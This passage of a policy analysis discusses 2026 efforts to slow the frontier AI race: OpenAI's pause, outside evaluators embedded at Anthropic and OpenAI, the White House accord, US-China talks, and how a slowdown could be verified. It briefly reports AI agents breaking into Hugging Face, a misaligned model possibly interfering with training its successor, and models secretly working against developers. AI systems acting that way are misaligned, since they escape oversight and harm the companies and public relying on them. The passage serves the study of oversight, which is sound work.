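The August pause did little visible harm. OpenAI released Astra six days after restarting its largest run, and customers using existing models lose nothing when training stops. Any loss of rank would show up later, in the model the delayed run produces. A pause of a few weeks also doesn't test the hardest case, in which a company can see it is about to lose the lead and must decide whether to wait.

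Not For Private Gain criticises OpenAI for having to improvise. The Preparedness Framework didn't describe any safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI had intended to add them before a model reached that level, but it designated Astra as critical before doing so. OpenAI had acknowledged on 18 August that the framework needed updating, but it used part of the pause to decide on precautions that it could have planned in advance.

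The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI may have been a less dramatic but more effective check. It has the power to hold back a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had formally asked for delays twice, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Under the restructuring agreements, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make safety decisions. Following that rule would remove the commercial incentive from those decisions, but only at OpenAI. The committee's members work part-time, and all except Kolter also sit on the company's board.

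### Letting outsiders in

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed with the aim. A company can let evaluators in without waiting for its rivals, which may be why this part of the plan has moved fastest.

Outside testers used to see a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Long before any customer uses a misaligned model, it might interfere with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where a model runs. Apollo has a stake in the argument because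 it was preparing to do embedded evaluation itself, but the summer's incidents support the argument.

On 15 October Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have conceded some of that control.

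Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. Evaluators at the lowest of three levels investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Under these terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
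|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with pre-approved staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, with a wider assessment still under discussion |
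| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, replied that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

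Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency". They show readers that something is missing, but not what the employee was worried about.

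Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the four organisations chosen, but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A promise to pause is one such commitment, so a rival might not learn whether OpenAI had kept it, even from a thorough report by all four.

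Evaluators can make it harder for a company to skip precautions unnoticed, but they don't change what it gains by going faster, and the companies don't intend them to. CNA says the companies are promoting evaluators as a way to develop AI safely "without slowing its development".

### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, to have an internal team check that these controls work, to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find.

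The accord may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions it. But both companies had promised evaluators more than two weeks before they signed, so it is hard to say how much the accord added.

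If better audits made safety research more productive, the laboratories in Gan's model would again race faster, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the improvement. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law. That would make the checks compulsory but still let each company choose its own speed.

Companies sometimes oppose mandatory rules. Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member and critic of the industry, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A successful lawsuit could make carelessness more expensive for one company, but only after the incidents had occurred.

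The United States and China began with a smaller aim. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump said he and President Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, Bessent had said the two countries would discuss how to keep the most powerful models away from groups such as terrorists. Both governments can want that without giving the other an advantage. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, which could at least stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

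A slowdown would be much harder to agree on. Bessent said the May talks were possible only because the United States was "in the lead", and that he doubted they would be happening if China were that far ahead. But a freeze agreed while the United States leads would keep China in second place. The American lead may therefore help to get China to negotiate but also give it a reason to refuse a slowdown, which is the deal that would matter most.

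### What a rival would need to see

To check that a company had slowed down, an outsider would have to know how much computing power it was using to develop more capable models, including in unannounced training runs. They would also have to know how the company was using its existing models, since those can do research too. Testing a finished model can't reveal any of this.

Gan's model implies that an inspector would have to notice a laboratory diverting less than one percentage point of its computing power. Under his common rule, each laboratory uses 0.06% of its computing power for capability research. If one secretly uses 1%, it finishes about 23 months before the others, and its chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to 74%.

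A milder rule would be easier to police. The best rule that delays the transition by no more than 12 months sets the research share at 7.7%, and secretly using another percentage point gains less than a month. But the milder rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, compared with 6% under the stricter one. Cheating gains less under the milder rule because Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing power only doubles the speed of research, so the first small amount adds the most speed. If progress depended on huge training runs, a cheat would gain less from diverting a small amount of computing power and would find a large diversion harder to hide.

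Inspectors would also have to understand what they saw. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had a total of six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Checking a data centre for a forbidden training run may be simpler than reconstructing what 1,200 agents were doing, but nobody has yet tried it between rival laboratories.

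Companies have reasons to keep this information private. Anthropic says it can't publish details of its computing power and training because they are commercially sensitive. Evaluators could review the information and tell a rival only whether the company had kept to an agreed limit. METR is an obvious candidate because it already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has announced that METR will check its speed.

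Even perfect inspectors could make matters worse, depending on how quickly their findings reach the firms. Clark explains in his summary of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* that each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If that news takes a year to arrive, a firm that waits for it has to race through another year of danger, so it may prefer to stop at once and hope that its rival does the same.

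If the news takes a month, a firm loses much less by waiting for it. Each firm may then keep going until it hears that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If the news takes a day, a firm can risk stopping first, because a sensible rival will follow almost immediately. These periods are only illustrations, but the model produces this pattern when firms trust each other moderately. As transparency increases, an agreement to stop early can collapse, then hold again once detection is fast enough.

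Firms are also reassured by proof that a rival has stopped, but seeing how close that rival is to overtaking them can have the opposite effect, as it usually does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. An inspection system meant to calm a race would therefore report quickly on whether companies were keeping to a limit and reveal little about what their models can do. The new evaluators do almost the reverse, studying how models behave and reporting at the end of projects that last weeks or months.

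### Antitrust, incumbents and the cost of waiting

Competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge others by a more lenient "rule of reason" that weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan notes that under Department of Justice guidance, qualifying joint ventures and work on industry standards fall under the rule of reason. He would distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting such limits would be harmless.

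The signatories of the White House accord plan to "meet regularly to establish standards". The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that this may raise antitrust concerns, even though the accord covers only safety controls. A law that set the pace of development for every company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't be making the agreement among themselves.

A slowdown might also protect the companies already in front. If everyone slows down by the same amount, the finishing order stays the same. This is harmless in Gan's model because the three laboratories start level, but a real company in fourth place would be agreeing to stay there. Audits and evaluators also cost a small company a larger share of its budget than they cost Google. And if the leaders write the standards, they may choose ones they already meet.

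The first two pauses of 2026 didn't have this effect, because the companies that stopped were leaders and their rivals were free to catch up. That is why a leader has little reason to stop alone. A rule could reduce the unfairness by applying only above a certain level of ability, so that companies further back could keep working until they reached it. The leaders would probably resist, because they would lose some of their advantage.

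A slowdown delays whatever good the technology would do, and this is the objection that affects the most people. Under Gan's common rule, AI that surpasses human scientists arrives more than four years later. At his discount rate, the delay reduces the value of what the laboratories are competing for by about 12%, but the rule raises their chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25% to 94%, so they are much better off overall.

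Gan's calculation leaves out everyone else. Customers might get more from existing models in the meantime, because laboratories would shift computing power from research to serving them. But a patient who needs a drug that only a better model could find might die waiting for it. Counting the people outside the industry whom a catastrophe would harm would make waiting look better. Whether waiting is worthwhile then depends largely on how dangerous the race is. If it carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule still cuts this to about 4%. Someone who thinks the chance is a small fraction of 1% would be giving up four years of new medicines for a very small reduction in risk.
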